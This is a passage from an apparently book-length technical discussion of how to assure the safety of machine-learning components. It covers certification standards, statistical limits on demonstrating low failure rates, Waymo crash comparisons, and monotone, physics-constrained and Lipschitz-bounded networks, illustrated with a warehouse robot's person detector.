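The York method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers similar ground, but its main product is a safety case. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe six stages. At the end of each, the developers fill in a template argument with the evidence they have produced, and the completed arguments fit into the safety case for the whole system. For the robot, the claims and evidence could look like this:

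| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The team has correctly defined the detector's role and the safety requirements it has to meet | System description and hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | The performance and robustness requirements are enough to meet those safety requirements | Derivation of the miss rate and the 2 m distance, with an expert review |
| 3. Data management | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts by light, posture and clothing, and checks of the labels |
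| 4. Model learning | The trained model meets its requirements during development | Record of design choices and results on the validation set |
| 5. Model verification | The model also meets them on realistic, difficult data that the developers did not use | Independent test results |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them on the robot | Tests on the robot's processor, with its own camera |

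McDermid and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in satellite detection of wildfires and in medical decision support. A team that included none of its developers applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system, which suggests that others can follow the method. But McDermid and colleagues admit that AMLAS does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. Two teams could complete all six stages, one with 300 test encounters and the other with 30,000, and only an assessor's judgement would determine whether either had enough evidence.

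Carmakers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, since December 2024. It extends two existing standards that cover different ways a detector can fail. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts a weight. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as an intact network that misses a cyclist against a low sun. Most of the failures people worry about in learned perception are of this second type.

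ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a lifecycle for the AI parts of a vehicle, from safety requirements through data sets, design and testing to monitoring on the road. The developers bring the results together in an assurance argument. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a format that ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must convert to one or withdraw within six years.

### What carries over from DO-178C

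Regulators in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C as the standard for software in aircraft. Under it, developers must meet between 26 objectives (at DAL D) and 71 (at DAL A). The joint committee first examined whether this and related standards could accommodate machine learning. It published the result as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which it calls its statement of concerns.

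SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a 2025 meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the gap in three points. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, while machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the design of a trained model. Engineers can trace source code to the functions it serves, but they cannot trace a model's weights in the same way.

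These concerns are mostly about the weights. The program that runs the network consists of loops, multiplications and additions, and engineers can assure it like any other code. Comparing the main groups of DO-178C objectives with a frozen network gives a mixed picture:

| DO-178C objective | Does it carry over to a frozen network? |
|---|---|
| Planning, version control and quality assurance | Yes, with the data sets and training settings included |
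| High-level requirements | Partly. They can set a miss rate, but cannot define what a person looks like |
| Low-level requirements, detailed enough to write code from | Only for the program that runs the network, because training sets the weights |
| Traceability from requirements to code | Only for the program that runs the network |
| Tests based on requirements | Yes, but for perception a pass gives a success rate on a sample of inputs |
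| Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise | Only in name |
| Compatibility with the target computer, including timing and memory | Yes |

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain the problem with coverage. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100%.

The committee's planned standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer above it for the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers verify this unit against requirements for its data and performance, then use DO-178C for the software that implements it. This division seems sensible because it keeps the established objectives where they work and doesn't rely on a review of the weights, which would find nothing.

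### Status of the standards and rules

ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft, and its publication date has slipped more than once. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The public could comment on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). An older EUROCAE page gave a publication target of the end of 2025, and the committee's slides gave June 2026. EUROCAE's current page for the group, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

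The first edition will cover only supervised learning with frozen models, and only up to DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for DAL A and B, the levels for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA also excludes A and B at first, and requires a learned component to meet all the requirements of its level.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. Its first proposal, dated 10 November 2025, responds to the European Union's AI Act, according to a paper EASA wrote for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had still not responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept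 paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

The FAA has started with individual applications instead. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on how to certify a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needs far more computation. The network falls under DAL D because it only gives advice. The case therefore shows that a regulator will accept a trained model, but only where its failure would have minor consequences.

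### Whether a learning process removes faults

When a reviewer finds a mistake in a line of code, a programmer corrects it, and the next stage of development starts with one fewer fault. A careful process can therefore give more confidence in conventional software than testing alone could. It is disputed whether training a network removes faults in the same way.

Some stages of learning assurance remove faults in this way. A reviewer can find and correct labels that mark crouching workers as pallets, or conversion software that swaps the red and blue channels of the image. But a network also makes errors when the labels are right and the software runs it properly. If the robot misses people in dark coats, nobody can identify a faulty weight. The developers add pictures of people in dark coats and retrain the network. This will probably help it detect them but, as Adelard warned, may introduce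 errors elsewhere.

The joint committee holds that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. In the same slides, it equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. "Correct" is therefore a weaker standard here than for the laser scanner's rule, since a detector could miss 1 person in 1,000 and still be correct.

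Learning assurance does not have to remove every fault if the assurance argument rests on the final test of the frozen model that will go into the robot. The earlier work on data makes the test result trustworthy by ensuring that the test set is independent and covers the operating domain. The FAA leans towards this view. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model, and it expects evidence about properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

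However, the claim can then be no stronger than the test. In testing, the robot's detector met a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters. At five encounters an hour, that limit allows 5 × 10⁻³ misses per hour, or 500 times the limit for SIL 1. To claim a lower rate without more testing, the developers would need to argue that the process itself makes failures rarer than the test can show.

Conventional standards depend on a similar argument, but one supported by decades of experience with conventional software in service. Aviation has little such experience with learned components, so the restriction to DAL C and below is reasonable until it has more. Applications like Collins's altitude adviser are a low-risk way to start gaining that experience.

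## The view that safety should be shown by a measured failure rate

Engineers find the failure rate of a relay by running many copies and counting how often they fail, without having to explain any single failure. Some engineers and statisticians would treat learned components the same way, by running them in conditions that represent their real use, counting the dangerous failures, and comparing the rate with the target.

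There are good reasons to judge safety by a measured failure rate. The targets in IEC 61508 are already rates, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat other risks numerically. Measurement also avoids some of the difficulties of learning assurance. Nobody has to define what a person looks like, because anyone watching a recording can see that the robot missed one, and nobody has to argue that a careful process leads to a low failure rate. Testing the complete robot also covers cases where the network and the laser guard miss the same person, which separate tests cannot do. The same measure works for human drivers, so they can be compared directly with automated ones.

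Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, write that ISO 26262 covers random and systematic errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software. They want new standards that cover both for machine learning. In their scheme, the engineering effort depends on how the model's error rate compares with the acceptable risk. If the error rate is far higher, another part of the system has to catch the errors. If the two are similar, engineers have to control both the model's errors and ordinary development faults. If the error rate is far lower, the ordinary faults matter more, and the existing standards are enough.

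### How a deterministic program can have a failure rate

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But in service, its inputs come from the outside world in an order nobody can predict, so its failures come at unpredictable times, even if the program always responds to the same input in the same way.

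A frozen network gets some inputs wrong, and its failure probability is the chance that the next input is one of them:

$$p = \sum_x Q(x)\,F(x)$$

Here *F*(*x*) is 1 if the network fails on input *x* and 0 if it does not. *Q*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in use, and engineers call the whole set of these probabilities the *operational profile*. For the warehouse robot, the sum might look like this when grouped by posture:

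| Posture of the person | Share of encounters | Misses in that posture | Contribution to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 98.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crouching | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lying down | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 100% | | 2.99 × 10⁻⁴ |

The robot misses about 1 person in 3,300. If the owner moves it to a repair workshop, where 10% of the people are crouching and 1% are lying down, it misses about 1 in 480 (2.1 × 10⁻³). Its failure probability is about seven times as high, although the network's weights are the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of a conventional program also always refers to a particular environment.

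On this account, Adelard's advice to treat a learned component's failures as random makes sense, even though they are systematic in principle. But the randomness comes from the inputs, so the comparison with relays has limits. When one relay wears out, an identical one beside it probably still works, but if one copy of a network fails on an image, an identical copy given the same image fails too. Adelard therefore warns that splitting a task among many identical AI systems may bring little benefit. Failures can also repeat over time. If the robot misses a mechanic in dark overalls under a shelf, it may well miss him again the next night.

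### How long the test has to run

A team first has to decide what counts as a failure. For the robot's detector, a failure is a missed person. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, consider a network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing drone is from the centreline. Small errors are normal in its estimates, so the paper describes the error with a probability distribution and relates that distribution to the probability that the aircraft strays beyond its permitted offset.

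Suppose that a component then gets through *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence, the team needs a test so long that the chance is at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. The 300 staged encounters in the robot's verification test follow this rule, with *p* = 1 in 100. For a failure rate *λ* per hour, the chance of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), so the test has to last about 3/*λ* hours. The upper limits of the four safety integrity levels then require the following:

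| Claim | Failure-free hours | One robot running continuously | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2: below 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| SIL 3: below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4: below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, because they assume no failures. If one failure occurs, the SIL 2 test has to last 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million. Even a component whose failure rate is a tenth of the SIL 2 limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours.

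A faster computer shortens only part of the testing. At five encounters an hour, the robot would have 15 million encounters in 3 million hours. If a computer needs 0.1 s to run the network on a recorded encounter, it can process them all in 17 days. But someone first has to record 15 million different encounters that represent the robot's work, and then establish whether each contained a person. Staging them at one a minute, day and night, would take 28 years. Butler and Finelli observe that checking a program's answer often takes much longer than producing it. Adelard says that for AI, a human usually has to review each test case.

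### The limits that Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini found

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, started from a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. That is one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

They also asked whether engineers could test a program, correct each fault they found, and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the first few corrections reduced the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the programmers would need to correct 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Rarer faults take longer to appear, so each further improvement needs more testing than the one before.

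Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If each test takes 0.1 s, engineers could demonstrate the same target in 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, whereas a flight control system receives ten or more a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what someone believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has this probability of running for another *t* hours:

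$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of 10⁹ hours without failure takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, unless the observer already has good reasons to trust the program. In one example, an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million essentially has to believe before testing that the program is that reliable.

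They apply the same reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed in the next with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. This is also a problem for learning assurance, since few learned components have been through it, let alone shown a very low failure rate afterwards.

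Conventional software faces the same limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that demonstrating such high reliability this way is very difficult. Engineers cannot easily relax the target either. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

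They suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. They cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which the failure probability claimed for safety-critical software could be no lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand. Demonstrating that takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible. Measured failure rates are most useful for modest claims like this one, where separate protection provides the rest of the safety.

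### Fleets, simulation and earlier evidence

A fleet shortens the test because each copy of the network encounters different inputs. A thousand robots could demonstrate the SIL 2 limit in about four months, provided they work in varied warehouses. But people are exposed to the robots before the evidence exists. If a conventional guard such as the laser scanner stops the robots, the team can record what the network would have done and count its misses without relying on the network.

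Simulation can produce millions of encounters without endangering anyone, including rare ones such as a worker falling in front of the robot. But it measures the failure rate in simulation, and the team has to show that the real rate is the same. Adelard has a related concern about training on simulated data, because even detailed simulations simplify reality, and nobody can say precisely how small changes in the data affect the model. Simulation is better suited to finding failures than to supporting a claim of one failure in a million hours.

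Evidence from development can also shorten the test. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which a group including Littlewood and Bloomfield introduced in 2011, uses this evidence but needs engineers to state only part of their prior beliefs. For example, they might say that, before the test, they are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement.

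Suppose that the team wants to claim a rate below *λ*\* = 10⁻⁶. The least favourable case puts the 90% at exactly *ε* = 10⁻⁷ and the remaining 10% just above *λ*\*, where a bad component is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If *θ* is the initial 90%, the confidence in the claim after *T* failure-free hours is

$$C = \frac{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta\,e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda^* T}}$$

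This reaches 95% after about 830,000 hours, compared with 3 million in the earlier calculation. If the engineers are initially only 50% sure, it takes 3.3 million hours, which saves nothing. The saving depends on justifying the initial 90% confidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a new kind of learned component.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues try to supply such evidence. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, much as the table above divides encounters by posture. For each cell, they estimate how often it occurs in use and what fraction of its inputs the classifier gets wrong. They multiply these two numbers for each cell and add up the results to get the probability of misclassifying a random input. They demonstrate the method on simulated underwater vehicles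 and a physical ground vehicle.

This makes testing more efficient, because engineers can concentrate on rare cells. In the warehouse, about 30,000 ordinary encounters would include 30 with a person on the floor, but a team could stage 30 in a day. The method's weakness is that it assumes the tested inputs represent the rest of their cell. Adelard notes that AI algorithms can fail far from the edge cases where engineers would expect trouble. A cell labelled "crouching, dim light, dark clothes" contains an enormous number of images, and a few hundred tests can easily miss a small group of images on which the network always fails.

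### What a driverless fleet has shown

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the most extensive data of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways, adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

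| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for crash rates with an exact Poisson method. For a count of 3, this gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the human figure is exact. For airbag deployments, with about 80 crashes compared with 437 for human drivers, the same calculation gives a reduction of between 77% and 85%.

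Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A service no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo compiles the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that American law requires and publishes their identifiers so that others can check its results. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The most serious category may be missing some crashes, because Waymo confirms them from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time. Since the total is only three, a few such cases could change the result noticeably. Another bias works against Waymo, because it does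 not correct the human figures for serious crashes that were never reported to the police. Only a very large error could explain the difference between Waymo's 3 crashes and the human figure of 58.

The data is therefore good evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same kinds of street. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. The United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. By the same rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was lower than that, and 2.5 billion to show that it was less than a tenth as high. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, driving 2.5 billion miles would take about 12 years.

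Aviation's target, a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, is even further away. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, they took about 18 million hours to drive 271.3 million miles, and their three serious crashes amount to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing that they meet aviation's target would take 3 billion hours without a serious crash, or more than 200 years at Waymo's pace. The record also covers the whole car, including its sensors and conventional software, so a safety case could not apply it to just one of the car's neural networks.

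### When the software or the surroundings change

All these calculations assume that the component stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even in conventional software a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program might become. They see no way to gain confidence in the correction except to run the corrected program for a long time. Retraining is a larger change, since, according to Adelard, even the order of the training data can affect a model significantly.

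On the strictest reading, hours run before an update therefore don't count as evidence for the new version. If a company retrains the network in its 1,000 robots every month, each version runs for about 730,000 hours. Even with no failures, this only supports a claimed failure rate of 3/730,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within SIL 1. After twenty years of monthly updates, the company still couldn't claim a lower rate for the version then in use. Waymo's total also covers many software releases, so it is evidence about how well Waymo develops and checks new versions, as well as about the cars now on the road.

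Some evidence can still be used after an update. The team can run the new network on recordings of old encounters and examine every case where it disagrees with the previous version. This works well for a detector, because the camera image does not depend on the network's answer. It works less well for steering, because a recording cannot show what the robot would have seen after taking a different turn. Recordings that the team used for retraining no longer provide an independent test.

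A new operating domain raises a similar problem even when the weights stay the same. If only the share of each posture changes, as in the move to the repair workshop, the team can put the new shares into the posture table and recalculate the total. But if the mechanics there wear overalls new to the network, the miss rates in the table may be wrong too, and only new tests can measure the correct rates. For the same reason, Waymo's comparison on city streets cannot show how safe its cars are on freeways.

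## The view that models should be built with a known structure

Retraining can change every weight in a network, but it preserves any property that follows from the model's mathematical form. Some researchers therefore want engineers to restrict, before training, what a model can learn, by building in known causes and choosing forms that people can inspect. This would remove, at the design stage, some of the alleged differences between machine learning and conventional software.

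### Removing the hazard in design

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, the IBM researcher Kush Varshney (2016) applies the principle of *inherently safe design*, which means removing a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, engineers can leave hydrogen out of an airship instead of adding a device to prevent ignition. In machine learning, the hazard is that a complex model may rely on a quirk of its training data that does not hold in use. Varshney suggests using models that people can interpret, so that they can find such quirks, and excluding inputs that do not causally affect the outcome.

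Suppose a model predicts brake wear from a robot's mileage, load and serial number. The serial number may predict wear well if the oldest robots happen to work in the busiest warehouse, but the prediction fails once someone moves them. Leaving the serial number out of the model prevents this error.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, concede that a model with a known structure may score worse on ordinary test data, where quirks of the training data still hold. They accept this because such a model leaves less uncertainty about unfamiliar conditions. They do not count explanations produced after training as inherently safe design, because an explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions.

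The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate than black boxes. She argues that a finite data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can understand. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

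Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, who include engineers from the testing company TÜV Nord and the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, consider a similar restriction in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (2024). They think it would probably help to allow only certain methods, for instance by writing rules for special kinds of neural network.

### A stopping distance that cannot shrink

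Suppose that a team wants the robot to learn its stopping distance from measured stops, because worn brakes and heavy loads make the simple formula inaccurate. An ordinary network could fit the measurements well and still predict a shorter distance at 1.7 m/s than at 1.6 m/s. To rule this out, the team can build a *monotone* network, whose output never falls when its input rises. It allows only weights of zero or more, and only activation functions (the non-linear functions between layers) that never decrease. A very small network of this kind is

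$$f(v) = 0.5\,\max(0,\,2v-1) + 0.3v$$

where *v* is the speed in m/s and *f* is the distance in metres. The weights are 2, 0.5 and 0.3. The −1 is a constant, and it can be negative because adding the same constant to two numbers does not change which is larger.

When *v* rises, 2*v* − 1 rises, so max(0, 2*v* − 1) either rises or stays at zero. Multiplying it by 0.5 does not reverse its direction. The term 0.3*v* also rises, so the sum must rise. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.8 m at 1 m/s and 0.5 × 3 + 0.6 = 2.1 m at 2 m/s.

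The same reasoning works for a network of any size. If *a* ≤ *b* and a function *g* never decreases, then *g*(*a*) ≤ *g*(*b*). If the next function *h* also never decreases, then *h*(*g*(*a*)) ≤ *h*(*g*(*b*)), and so on through every layer. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, state this as a general result for networks with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations. An assessor can therefore show that the predicted distance never shrinks as speed rises just by checking that no weight is negative, without testing the network's behaviour. A short program can do this check even for millions of weights.

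Training has to keep the weights in the permitted range. A simple way to do this, described in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), is to square each weight before using it. The paper's medical model predicts the probability that a patient has had a certain outcome by a given time, and this probability cannot fall as time passes.

The guarantee covers the direction of the curve but not its height. At 0.5 m/s, *f* predicts 0.15 m, while the earlier formula, 0.3*v* + *v*²/3, gives 0.23 m, so a robot relying on *f* would start braking 8 cm too late.

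Gauffriau and colleagues, two of whom were on secondment from Airbus, show how to guarantee the height as well. They mention the braking distance of autonomous vehicles as an application. For the robot, they divide the speed range into steps and require the network's prediction at the lower end of each step to be at least the distance the robot needs at the upper end. Between 1.0 and 1.1 m/s, for example, *f* is never below 0.80 m, and the robot never needs more than 0.73 m. Neither curve ever falls, so checking the ends of each step covers every speed in between.

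If the team adds a constant 0.2 m to *f*, the condition holds for all twenty steps of 0.1 m/s from 0 to 2 m/s. These twenty comparisons prove that the prediction is long enough at every speed in the range, whereas twenty successful tests of an ordinary network would prove nothing about the speeds in between. The drawback is that the robot is more cautious than necessary. At 1.5 m/s, it allows 1.65 m but needs only 1.2 m.

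The proof assumes that the true distance also rises with speed and that the team knows its value at the end of each step. The choice of activation limits the curve's shape. With max(0, *x*) and non-negative weights, the curve can bend upwards but never level off. This suits a stopping distance but not, for example, the charge in a battery as it fills.

Monotone networks can also form part of a safety proof. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) and *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) use them to learn barrier certificates, functions that prove a system starting in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one.

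### Physics outside the range of the data

If the warehouse later lets the robot run at 3 m/s, the proof no longer applies, because it covers speeds only up to 2 m/s. The learned curve still rises with speed, but too slowly. At 3 m/s it predicts 3.6 m, including the extra 0.2 m, but the robot needs 3.9 m.

Agrell and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a model that has learned from about 8,500 shots at a golf tournament which club to use for each distance. On Earth, the longest shots come from clubs that launch the ball low with little backspin. On the Moon, there is almost no air for spin to act on, so the ball goes farthest when launched more steeply, up to 45°. The pitching wedge, which gives the shortest shots on Earth, gives the longest on the Moon. The model would recommend the wrong club there, but someone with the equation for the ball's flight could find the right one just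 by changing the values for gravity and air.

They conclude that engineers should use physics to extrapolate, and data to learn about variation that physics does not predict, such as how far golfers miss their aim. DNV's *Probabilistic machine learning for safety-critical applications*, which describes a follow-up project, divides the work similarly. Engineers state what depends on what, for instance that stronger material gives higher capacity, and the data determines by how much.

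The robot's team could do this by training a network to predict only the deceleration *a* from the load and the state of the brakes. Conventional code would then calculate the distance as 0.3*v* + *v*²/(2*a*). If the team also restricted *a* to between 0.8 and 1.5 m/s², the calculated distance at 1.5 m/s would always be between 1.2 m and 1.86 m, whatever the network predicted. Agrell and colleagues describe such constraints as putting "a black-box model inside a white box".

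Many physics-informed models discourage violations of physical laws without ruling them out, by adding a penalty to the training loss when a prediction breaks a law. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) distinguishes requirements built into a network's architecture from constraints applied during learning. A safety case can rely on a built-in requirement without testing it, whereas a penalty only makes the model more likely to pass its tests.

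Any mistake in the built-in knowledge becomes part of the model. If the brakes sometimes deliver only 0.6 m/s², the lower limit of 0.8 m/s² prevents the model from predicting a long enough stopping distance in those cases, however much data the team collects. Agrell and colleagues limit their proposal to problems where causal knowledge is available, at least in principle.

### What the constraints cost in accuracy

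The clearest measurements come from lending. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares models trained with and without constraints, such as a rule that more debt relative to income can never lower the predicted risk. The models predict loan defaults and bankruptcies from five public datasets, using three software libraries for models built from decision trees. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2% on large datasets, but the loss reached 2–3% on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. The largest loss, about 2.9%, would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78.

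*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) compares monotone and unconstrained networks that process sequences. Across five settings, the monotone network's AUC differed from that of the better unconstrained network by −0.0004 to +0.0023. The monotone network could represent the true relationship in these settings, so the result shows that a correct constraint can be imposed with almost no loss of AUC.

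Rudin's evidence is about simplicity more than monotonicity. In data from Broward County, Florida, a learned list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison does not show that three rules can match a neural network. Her work on electrical failures in New York is more relevant, since the performance of learning algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and larger improvements came from reading the models and correcting the data errors this revealed.

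A small loss of accuracy can also be misleading. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) argues that the reported loss depends largely on which other inputs the model is free to use, because a model can satisfy a monotone constraint by ignoring the constrained input. Suppose the robot's model receives both speed and motor current, which tends to rise with speed, and the team constrains only the speed. The model can then rely mostly on the current and lose hardly any accuracy. But the guarantee holds only while the current stays the same, so the predicted distance could still shrink as the robot speeds up. The team has to either constrain or leave out every input that changes with speed.

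None of these tasks is a safety function, and AUC is an average over ordinary cases. A constraint that lowers AUC by 0.2% could have a much larger effect, good or bad, on the rare cases that matter for safety.

### Images have no variable called "person"

The main objection is that these methods suit tasks with a few meaningful inputs, while much of the demand for neural networks comes from tasks such as vision. A camera image consists of hundreds of thousands of brightness values, none of which has a fixed relationship to the answer that a designer could constrain. A bright pixel may be evidence of a person in a reflective jacket, but a person in a black coat would make the same pixel dark. Checking ranges step by step also becomes impossible with so many inputs. At twenty steps per input, one input needs 20 comparisons, four need 160,000 and ten need about 10 trillion. Gauffriau and colleagues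 reduce the number by using larger steps where the function changes little, but they accept that their method only works with a moderate number of inputs.

One constraint does work on images, because it does not require the inputs to have any meaning. A *Lipschitz-bounded* network limits how fast its outputs can change. If the bound is *L*, changing the image by a distance *r* changes the outputs by at most *L* × *r*. Designers can obtain such a bound by limiting how much each layer amplifies a change and multiplying the limits together. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this certifies a prediction. If the highest score leads the next by a margin *M*, no change smaller than

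$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer, where *r* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The network calculates the scores anyway, so the certificate costs almost nothing.

In one example, an ordinary network classified a small photograph with a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 could reverse the answer. With a Lipschitz-bounded network, the answer was guaranteed to stay the same for any change up to 0.24. The photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.24 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee therefore covers slight sensor noise, but not the change in an image when a worker crouches or puts on a different coat.

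Brau and colleagues also stress that the certificate proves that the network's output is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical images. Training for a larger guaranteed distance lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The calculation of *L* can also go wrong. One common method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

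*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the technique to networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters and raised certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. But bounding the network does not by itself bound the whole machine. *APECS* (2025), which uses such a network in a control system, has to derive a separate bound for the complete controller because the two bounds do not change in proportion.

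Rudin accepts that reducing the number of pixels a model uses makes no sense. For images, she instead proposes networks built to reason by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head and feathers to typical examples of the species, and these matches determine the answer. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. In the warehouse, an engineer could see that the network recognises people mainly by their jackets, and retrain it. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so nothing guarantees that it will match a crouching worker to any of its examples of people.

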